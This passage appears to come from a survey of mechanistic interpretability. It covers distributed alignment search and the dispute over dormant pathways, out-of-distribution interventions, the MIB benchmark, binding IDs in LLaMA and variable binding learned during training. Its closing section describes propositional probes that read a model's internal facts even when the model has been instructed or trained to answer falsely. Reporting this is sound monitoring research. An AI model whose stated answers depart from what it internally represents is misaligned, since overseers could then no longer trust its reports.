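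Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the trained MLP. This worked even better than the direction in the trained MLP, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components when one passes information to the other through the residual stream. The MLP receives this information whether or not it uses it, and its output weights can write in any direction of the stream, so a search can combine a direction that carries the information with one that affects the later component.

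### Changing a fact

A second experiment tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP's hidden layer so that swapping activations along it would make the model give the other fact's answer, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Many of these swaps worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers swapped the whole hidden layer or removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore.

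This may explain why facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them. Meng and colleagues developed a way to change a fact permanently with a small adjustment to an MLP's output weights, and Hase and colleagues found that it works even in those layers. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every swap along one direction, some edit of this kind has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. A successful edit may therefore also work by opening an unused pathway, so it is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

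### What the reply disputes

Several developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree with Makelov et al. about what these numbers mean.

Some of Wu and colleagues' objections are empirical. GPT-2 answers about 92% of the prompts correctly, so they regard an IIA of 4% as a failed search, not a false discovery. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components carry the signal together, so one that moves the log-odds halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that log-odds can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. However, GPT-2 starts with much higher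 average odds, about 27 to 1, and a 47% fall in the log-odds would reduce them to about 6 to 1.

Their objection to the second experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so the results support only a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer. Geiger, who co-authored the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) as an author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They write that the effect appears to be strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

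The remaining objections concern what counts as a real representation. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a true representation need not exclude those directions. They apply the test used on GPT-2 to $h_3$ in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the unit that carries x. The output depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). For $h_3$ this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping it alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject $h_3$.

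The result of 1.8 depends on using this vector at its reduced length. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues instead swapped along the entire line containing such a vector. Doing the same in the copying network gives 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), because the network has only one output and so the readable parts of all directions lie on the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, but it is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

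Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the copying network depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0) becomes one of the axes, that axis carries x to the output, and $h_3$ becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, and that there are good reasons to treat these as separate parts.

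Equivalently, the MLP contains two pathways that normally cancel out. In the copying network, a swap along (1, −1, 0) changes the output from 1 to −3, exactly the opposite of the change along (1, 1, 0). Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain strong pathways that happen to cancel.

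No measurement can show which description is right, but the random-weights result matters for anyone trying to locate a concept. If a direction works equally well in an untrained MLP, we can use it to control the output, but we can't use it to learn what the trained MLP contributes.

### Activations that no input produces

Every input to the copying network produces an activation of the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) never occurs in normal use. A swap takes its replacement values from a real input, but combining part of one real activation with the rest of another can create an activation that no input produces. The proof that non-linear maps can fit any algorithm relies on such combinations.

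Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some swaps of coordinates between natural activations will produce activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

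They also measured the problem in three common methods:

- Boundless DAS, using the price-comparison experiment with Alpaca.
- Adding the average difference between two classes of activations.
- Replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of features.

The earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For each method, this distance was always greater between natural and altered activations than between two sets of natural ones.

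Such divergence can be harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, or if they use only the sign of a value, not its exact size. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead a researcher who is studying the steps in between.

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how divergence can mislead. It assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three hidden units is positive, and to class B otherwise. The researchers try to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the classes:

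| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both changed inputs as A, as predicted. But it uses unit 3 to classify the first one, and unit 3 is inactive for every natural input. Someone who looked only at the outputs would wrongly conclude that the change had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

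The hidden activity can also cause a different error later. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal from the context that makes C more likely. With natural activations, the network answers C only when the signal exceeds 1.25, but after the change to the first B input, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with a signal below 0.75 would see the intended answer every time.

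### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the loss that DAS minimises. Suppose a swap should produce an activation in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs for which the high-level model assigns these values, and averages them. With $\hat{h}$ for the activation after the swap and $h_{CL}$ for this average, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss is

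$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

The first term penalises distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is $\varepsilon \mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$, where ε sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$. In the Alpaca experiment, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

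The researchers also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces that stand for high-level variables and replaces the usual DAS loss completely. They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes:

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified CL loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

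Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was already almost perfect, so the researchers tested whether the subspaces would transfer to new classes. They divided the classes into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other. The modified loss did better, and across 30 runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new group.

This is encouraging, but the transfer result comes only from artificial data. The loss penalises harmless and misleading divergence alike. Grant and colleagues also say that reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The target is an average, which may not itself be a natural activation. In their three-unit example, the average of the two A inputs sums to zero, so the network would classify it as B.

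### Checks for a suspicious swap

A careful study can combine several checks, since each one rules out a different problem.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new pairs with new wording | A subspace that fits only its training pairs | An unused pathway that works on new inputs too |
| Swap the whole component as well | An effect that exists only when the swap separates parts that normally cancel out | A whole swap can also fail because it overwrites other information |
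| Give the component random weights | An effect that depends only on where the component is | Unused pathways that training happened to create |
| Measure the distance from natural activations | Large departures from normal use | Small departures to which later layers are sensitive |
| Look for units that become active only after the swap | Pathways through normally silent units | Unusual combinations of active units |
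| Repeat the swap in other contexts | Hidden changes in the contexts tested | Changes in all other contexts |

Testing on held-out pairs did not reveal that the direction in GPT-2's MLP was misleading. Makelov and colleagues tried names, objects, places and a sentence template that had not appeared in training, and the direction still lowered the log-odds by 46.7%. Testing on new pairs does reveal ordinary overfitting. When the researchers trained DAS on prompts with only two names, the resulting direction worked much better on those prompts than on varied ones.

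Choosing the swap that stays closest to natural activations can also select the wrong one. In the copying network, the misleading swap produces (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 from the nearest natural activation, while the accepted swap of $h_3$ produces (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.8 away.

The most direct test for a dormant pathway is to measure which components write to the direction without any intervention. For the direction in GPT-2's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues measured the contribution of every attention head and MLP. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal wrote different values for the two name orders. The MLP in layer 8 barely distinguished the two orders normally, but did so strongly when the researchers swapped along its direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where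 everything that earlier components send to later layers at the same token passes through the vector being swapped.

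## A benchmark of methods for locating variables

The studies so far can't show which method locates variables best, because each study used its own networks, tasks, input pairs and scoring. DAS reached about 90% on Alpaca's price comparisons and about 70% on the order of names in GPT-2, but the difference may come entirely from the tasks. Researchers who propose a new method also tend to choose the test that compares it with older ones.

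*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes these choices in advance. One of its tracks tests every method on the same models, high-level variables and counterfactual pairs. Researchers can submit new methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on held-out test data.

| Task | High-level variables | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Position of the right answer, and its letter | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
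| Multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy) | The same | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Two-digit addition | Whether to carry a one | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Indirect object identification | Position and identity of the repeated name | GPT-2 small |
| Facts about cities (RAVEL) | Country, continent and language | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |

MIB scores methods by IIA on every task except indirect object identification, where it measures how far the model's preference between the two names is from the predicted preference. The test pairs include only inputs that the model answers correctly without a swap. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few tokens and kept the best result. They reported the average over all layers and the score at the best layer. A high average means a method finds the variable in much of the network, but no method can find it in layers where it is absent.

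### The position of an answer and its letter

The high-level model for multiple-choice questions first finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives the example "Coconuts are brown. What color are coconuts?", followed by four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the answer is C. The table shows what should happen when we swap in activations from three source questions.

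| Source question | Its own answer | Prediction if the swap carries the position | Prediction if it carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels X, C, P, A, with the fourth option right | A | A | A |
| Labels K, B, Q, D, with the second option right | B | C | B |
| Labels K, B, Q, D, with the fourth option right | D | A | D |

If only the position differs between base and source, both hypotheses predict the same answer. If only the labels differ, swapping the position should change nothing. The most informative pairs differ in both, because the two predictions, A and D, then differ from each other and from the original answer, C.

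MIB includes all three kinds of pair, so a method that changes nothing still scores about 33% for the position. Chang and colleagues criticise such mixtures for this reason.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* looked more closely at layer 17 of Gemma-2, using 44 pairs on which the two hypotheses predict different letters:

| What the experimenters swapped | Answer predicted by the position (%) | Answer predicted by the letter (%) |
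|---|---|---|
| Subspace that DAS found for the position | 77.3 | 5.3 |
| Whole vector | 45.5 | 13.6 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | 6.8 |

The DAS subspace carries the position and not the letter. On about 41% of the pairs, swapping the whole vector gave an answer that fits neither hypothesis.

The experimenters then changed the labels without retraining the subspace. With lowercase letters in both questions, every swap worked. When the base question had digits as labels, its answer followed the source's position in only 45–49% of pairs, although Gemma-2 answers 95% of such questions correctly. The model apparently doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits, so testing only lettered questions would have made its mechanism look too simple.

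### Five methods compared

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four simpler ways to choose what to swap. The crudest swaps the whole vector. The second swaps selected neurons, by which they mean individual numbers in the vector. The third uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

The fourth uses sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction, chosen from a list with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but they hope each feature will correspond to one they can recognise. To test a variable, the experimenter rewrites the base and source activations as features, replaces the relevant feature weights in the base with those from the source, and converts the result back into an activation.

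A learned mask selects which neurons, components or features to swap. The table gives the average IIA over the layers of Llama-3.1 in percent, with the best layer in parentheses. The last column, from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, shows the result of swapping a random subspace the same size as the one DAS uses.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole vector | Random |
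|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) | 16 (31) |
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 33 (33) |
| Science questions: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) | 17 (28) |
| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) | 33 (33) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 26 (26) |
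| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) | 62 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | 51 (51) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) | 56 (57) |

DAS had the highest average for every variable and, by a narrow margin, the smallest error on indirect object identification. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons in every row, even though they are meant to be better units than neurons.

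The methods differ less in their best-layer scores, especially for the letter. Near the end of the network, the last token's vector probably holds the finished answer, so copying the whole vector is enough to transfer the letter. This copying doesn't work for the position, because it transfers the letter too.

### Where every method does poorly

No method did well on the carry in addition. Suppose the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. The units add up to more than 9 only in the base, so swapping the carry should lower the base's answer to 82. That is also the source's answer, so MIB needs other pairs to reject a swap that copies the whole sum. Half of MIB's pairs are random, and about half of those should leave the answer unchanged, which explains why a random subspace scores 26%.

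Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly.

A third possibility is that some swaps move the carry but disrupt the rest of the answer. Gemma-2 writes a sum as several tokens. At layer 19, swapping the subspace from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* produced the predicted sum 46% of the time. When the experimenters compared only the model's probabilities for the sum with a carry and the sum without one, the predicted sum was more probable 71% of the time. This is still weak evidence, since choosing between the two at random would give 50%.

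The published scores for this task are also inconsistent. DAS averages 56% for the carry in Gemma-2 in the conference version of *MIB*, but 31% in the latest version. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* could reproduce only the lower figure from the released code.

### Changing a city's country without its continent

The three variables for cities come from *RAVEL* (2024), an earlier benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues that tests whether a method can separate related attributes. Suppose the base is a question about Paris and the source is about Tokyo. If a method swaps only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that it is in Europe and that its people speak French.

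RAVEL gives each method two scores. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave answers about other attributes unchanged. The table shows ideal results for three swaps.

| Question about Paris | Swap of the country alone | Swap of everything about the city | Swap with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
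| Country | Japan | Japan | France |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Europe |
| Language | French | Japanese | French |
| Cause score | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Isolation score | 100% | 0% | 100% |

RAVEL averages the two scores, so a swap that copies everything and a swap that does nothing both get 50%. MIB has a similar balance, because the question in half of its pairs is about the attribute that the experimenter swaps. Some cities share a continent or a language, which probably explains why a random subspace scores a little above 50% on MIB.

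The scores for cities are poor against that baseline. In Llama-3.1, sparse autoencoder features score slightly lower on average than random directions for country and language, and only two points higher for continent. DAS scores 13 points higher than the random subspace for continent, but only 7 points higher for country and language.

The isolation score also assumes that the network stores the attributes separately. If the network instead computes a city's continent from its country, a swap that changes Paris's country to Japan will also change its continent to Asia. The network would then fail the isolation test even if the swap had changed exactly the right variable.

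In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods. The best was a version of DAS that is also trained to keep the answers to questions about other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS later improved on it in Llama3-8B.

### Later results

A 2025 workshop invited researchers to submit methods to MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the part on locating variables. That team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a simple non-linear function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tested a third method, PSI, which learns a linear subspace as DAS does but takes its training targets from the model's own answers.

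The table compares the original DAS scores for Llama-3.1 with the highest averages reported for these three methods.

| Variable | DAS in MIB | Best later score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: letter | 94 | 98 | PSI |
| Colour questions: position | 77 | 81 | DAS with a small network |
| Science questions: letter | 88 | 97 | PSI |
| Science questions: position | 74 | 80 | PSI |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 53 | DAS with a non-linear function |
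| City: continent | 75 | 84 | DAS with a non-linear function |
| City: country | 58 | 70 | Both extensions of DAS |
| City: language | 63 | 72 | Both extensions of DAS |

The largest gains are on cities, but they come from non-linear methods. Arad and colleagues call for more controls because such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' results suggest. One such control would be to repeat the search on a Llama with random weights.

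PSI's lead over DAS comes partly from more data and longer training. With the same training budget, DAS scored 91.7% and PSI 90.2% for the position in layer 17 of Gemma-2. None of the three methods has improved on DAS for the carry in Llama-3.1.

### What the best method is told

DAS trains on the same kind of prediction that MIB uses to score it, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features before anyone chooses a variable. If the autoencoder's features divide the position of an answer among many concepts, the mask can only select features, not change them.

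The comparison therefore favours DAS when a researcher already knows which variable to look for and can specify the right answer for each swap. It doesn't show which method is better at discovering variables nobody has proposed, since DAS requires a proposed variable. The scores for sparse autoencoders may even overstate how well they discover variables, because the mask that selects their features is also trained on the high-level model's predictions.

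Other unsupervised methods may do better. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. A concept can then occupy a group of neighbouring regions instead of a single direction. On MIB, this method did better than sparse autoencoders, beat the mask over neurons on five of eight tasks, and was often competitive with DAS.

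PSI still requires supervision, but less of it. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the possible answers in order and states that the base should take on the source's position, without needing to know which answer is right. This helps less with the carry in addition, because the researcher has to solve the problem to list the two possible sums.

Training on the model's own answers also changes what the search finds. Gemma-2 wrongly answered about a fifth of the science questions used for training. The experimenters trained one subspace on the model's own probabilities for the four options and another on the correct answers, then tested both on 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. Swapping the first subspace transferred the model's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the second. Training on correct answers had fitted the second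 subspace more to the task and less to what the model computed. MIB leaves out questions the model gets wrong, and on its test pairs the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher.

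## How language models link two or three entities to their attributes

Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." and is then asked where Bob lives. The model can store the capital of Thailand in its weights, because that fact is the same in every text. Where Bob lives can change from one text to the next while the weights stay the same, so the link between Bob and Thailand must be in the activations that the model computes for this text.

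Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity is called binding. A list of the two names and two countries in a text is not enough, because swapping which name goes with which country would leave the list unchanged.

### A tag for each pair

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that language models give each entity-attribute pair an abstract tag called a binding ID. The tag depends on which pair it is (the first or the second, for example) but not on which entity or attribute the pair contains. The model stores the tag with the entity at the entity's token and with the attribute at the attribute's token. When a question mentions an entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching tag.

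They also proposed that the model attaches a tag by simple addition. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k, the activations are

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ encode the content and $b_E$ and $b_A$ encode the tag. The two tag vectors for a pair can differ, as long as later computations can recognise that they belong together.

The model could do the task in at least two other ways. It could write "Alice" directly into the activations for "France", or match names with countries by their positions in the text.

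### Three tests on LLaMA 30B

Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal mainly on LLaMA 30B. In each test, they changed a token's activations in every layer at once and held the rest of the passage's activations fixed. The tests therefore show how the model uses stored links, not how it builds them.

In the first test, the researchers replaced an attribute's activations with those from another passage. Suppose the original passage says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the other passage begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". Copying the activations for "Italy" over those for "France" should make the model place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Swaps of this kind had the predicted effect. If the activations for "Italy" had contained a link to Carol by name, the model would have had no country for Alice. When the researchers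 also replaced the name's activations, the model gave the new city for the new name. When asked about the old name, it assigned roughly equal probability to each possible answer.

Both countries come from the first pair in their passages, so this test can't rule out matching by position. LLaMA adds position information in each layer, when attention heads compare tokens, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two names in small steps until they had swapped, and then did the same with the countries. If the model matched them by position, its answers should have switched. Moving the names made almost no difference. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favours whichever country comes later, regardless of whom the question is about.

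Order still matters in another way, because Feng and Steinhardt measured the tags of the first and second pairs. Dai and colleagues later found a small subspace that encodes this order and controls which attribute the model links to each entity. Retrieval by order becomes unreliable in longer lists.

The third test exchanged the tags. The researchers subtracted the first name's activations from the second name's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The names vary from sample to sample, so their contributions should cancel and leave only the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first name's activations and subtracting it from the second's gives each name the other's tag, and the same procedure works for countries. The table shows accuracy measured against the original pairs.

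| What they exchanged | Matching tags after the exchange | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Alice–France, Bob–Thailand | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags of the countries | Alice–Thailand, Bob–France | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags of the names | Alice–Thailand, Bob–France | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | Alice–France, Bob–Thailand | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | Alice–France, Bob–Thailand | 0.97 | 1.00 |

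An accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city, since a model that had merely lost track of the pairs would still be right about half the time. The recovery after a double exchange is even better evidence, because an intervention that damaged the activations would do more damage when applied twice. Random vectors applied to either side alone hardly changed the accuracy, so the direction of the change matters and not just its size.

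The method adds an average difference to activations, an intervention that Grant and colleagues found pushes them away from their natural range. The double exchange and the random vectors make an accidental effect less likely, but neither shows that the altered activations are natural.

The tags are less like symbols than the high-level model suggests. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two tags and then added back combinations of tag vectors from passages with three people. Many combinations that LLaMA would not normally use worked as tags if the two were far enough apart, but accuracy fell towards 50% when they were close together. A causal model with a discrete variable for "first pair" or "second pair" predicts the usual answers, but it leaves out the distances that determine when LLaMA makes mistakes.

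### Other tasks and other models

Feng and Steinhardt then used tag differences from one task in another. They erased the tags in passages about three people and the capitals they live in, and replaced them with tags estimated from a different kind of passage. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
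| Foods that people like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| Sentence-long descriptions of people | 0.47 |
| No tags | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The passages in the second row put the pairs in one sentence, "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so the tags can't just be markers for sentences. The shapes task has colours as entities and shapes as attributes, so its result of 0.71 is good evidence that the model reuses the same tags for different subjects.

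Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested used these tags, and exchanging them worked better in larger models. The models also used the tags in reasoning that took several steps. In one task for LLaMA 65B, the passage says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan. The model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people, fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when the researchers exchanged the tags on one side, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they exchanged the tags on both sides.

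A multiple-choice format gave a different result. The prompt contains two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and an instruction to classify a film review. LLaMA 30B could not do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions. In the source prompt, they swapped the labels to "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". They copied only the activations at the end of each option, where the tokens are the same in both prompts.

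If the model used binding IDs, these activations would contain the word "negative" and the tag for the first option in both prompts, so the swap would change nothing. Instead, it almost completely reversed which label the model gave. The activations must have contained the option together with its label, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. The change of model complicates the comparison, but a later version of Tulu does use tags for people and countries, so the format is probably responsible for the difference. A monitoring tool that looked only for matching tags would miss links of this kind.

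### How binding develops during training

Feng and Steinhardt found the tags in LLaMA after its training had finished. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) followed how binding developed during training in a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters. They trained it on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and a last line naming the letter whose value the network must give. To find w here, the network has to follow three steps back to 2 and ignore any other chains that branch off along the way.

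Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | Up to 56% | The answer is often the digit in line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | Up to more than 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The early lines are a good guess because long chains tend to start there. To see what replaced this guess, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and used interchange interventions to trace the new digit through the network. In most programs the digit moved along the chain, one assignment at a time, through layers 6 to 9. The traces were weaker for the later steps of long chains.

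However, when the answer was in line 1, the first layers usually moved the digit straight to the end of the program. The network had kept its early guess and added the general method. So one high-level model describes the network on some inputs and another describes it on the rest, much as the crude hypothesis about GPT-2 small held only for a certain kind of statement.

The difference also predicts where the network fails. It was trained on chains of up to four steps but could follow chains of up to 13 if the answer was not in the first two lines. When the answer was in line 1, accuracy dropped sharply on programs much shorter or longer than those used in training.

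Wu and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for digits and letters. They used probes to choose 10 principal components that predict the digit and 26 that predict the letter. Swapping only those components gave the intended result 92.17% of the time for digits and 87.08% for letters. But probes usually could not recover a full table of letters and values at the end of each line. At the best layer, they gave the right value for only 30.87% of the letters assigned so far and recovered the whole table in 8.90% of cases.

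*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B texts about moving objects between seven boxes and found that probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the last token's activations.

Wu and colleagues suggest that their network tracks only the links it needs for the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question comes last and this kind of transformer has no access to later tokens. When it processes the assignments, it has no information about which chain will matter. It more likely stores the values at many different tokens, where a probe on a single vector would not find them all. Recovering a model's representation of a situation may therefore require combining information from many tokens.

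Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether symbolic mechanisms depend on the training data or on the transformer's design. In their main task, the network receives three tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and must add a third that completes the same pattern. For example, "sun moon" should be followed by "sun" after "cat dog cat", and by "moon" after "cat dog dog".

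The researchers computed the average activation at the third token for each pattern and replaced one average with the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. They measured the flip rate when the network first reached 95% accuracy.

| What they varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate (%) | More diverse training | Flip rate (%) |
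|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | About 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100 |
| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Tokens restricted to one role, A or B | All | About 0 | None | 98 |

The low flip rate with 200 examples is expected, because the network did not learn the task. In the last row, where every token always had the same role, the network still answered new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but it could do so by memorizing each token's role. With a small vocabulary, it failed when the researchers reversed those roles.

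The flip rate for small vocabularies rose long after accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller transformer, with 0.53 million parameters instead of 85.9 million, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it learned the 50-token task. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Larger LLaMA and Pythia models have stronger tags, which seems to conflict with this result, but they learned from text far too varied for such shortcuts to help much.

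Changes to the transformer's design made little difference, and even a plain feed-forward network without attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs.

In a second task, the network reads two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and should answer "tall". Swapping the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" at the query switched the answer every time, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. The answer switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and 44% of the time when each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute.

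Li and Webb interpret these vectors as binding IDs, but the input always has the same five slots, so the attribute of the second pair is always the fourth token. The vector might encode "second pair" or "fourth token", and distinguishing them would require something like the test that moved positions in LLaMA.

### Reading out who lives where

If a model marks each entity and its attribute with matching tags, an observer could in principle use the tags to list the facts the model has extracted from a text, without questioning it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that does this for Tulu-2-13B. The passages they used describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

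The tool first uses linear probes to find the tokens that stand for names, countries, occupations and foods. For each attribute, it then picks the name with the most similar tag and outputs a statement such as "Carol lives in Italy". This works for combinations that never occurred in training, because the probes only have to learn individual words.

The hard part is measuring the similarity. The researchers began by moving the two pairs' tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess. They then shifted the names' activations in opposite directions by a vector x, and the countries' by a vector y. Let F(x, y) be the average probability that the model now gives to the right answers. F is 0.5 without any shift, and it rises if x and y work together as matching tags. The matrix of second derivatives

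$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

shows which directions for names go with which directions for countries. The researchers kept the 50 most important of the 5,120 directions.

To check that the model uses this subspace, the researchers swapped its contents between names in passages with three people. The swaps exchanged the right attributes for every pair of names, although they had computed H from passages with only two people. DAS, also trained on passages with two people, found a subspace that could exchange the first and second tags but not the second and third, because its training pairs required it to learn only the difference between the first two.

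The next table compares the tool with asking the model directly. The first number in each cell is the share of passages for which all six statements were right. The second is the overlap with the true statements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
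| Stories in Spanish | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer them wrongly | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

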